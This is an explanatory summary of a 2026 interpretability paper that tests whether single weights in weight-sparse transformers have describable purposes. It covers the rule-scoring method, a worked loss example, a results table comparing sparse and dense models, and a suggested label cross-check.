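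*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether single weights have a describable purpose. A program sets a weight to zero and finds the places in a text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then proposes up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark". To score a rule, the program restores the weight only where the rule applies.

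Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, those places account for 80% of the effect. If restoring it only everywhere else lowers the loss to 2.009, those places account for 10%. The rule passes because the program requires at least 75% where the rule applies and at most 25% elsewhere. A rule that applies to more than half of all tokens fails automatically, which excludes vague descriptions.

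| Model | Weights with a rule that passes on the original text | Weights with a rule that passes reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Individual weights are much easier to describe in the sparse models, although most still have no reliable description. In Pythia-70m, 12% of nonzero weights had a rule that fitted the text used to derive it, but hardly any of those rules held up on new text. A program that proposes 100 explanations can find a plausible one even for a weight that has no simple purpose.

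Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe when a weight matters without labeling the units it connects. If a separate method labeled those units, a program could check whether the two labels agree with the weight's description. For example, a weight between units labeled "opening quotation mark" and "inside a string" should matter mainly near quoted text. If the description said the weight matters near speech verbs, that would be a reason to recheck both labels.
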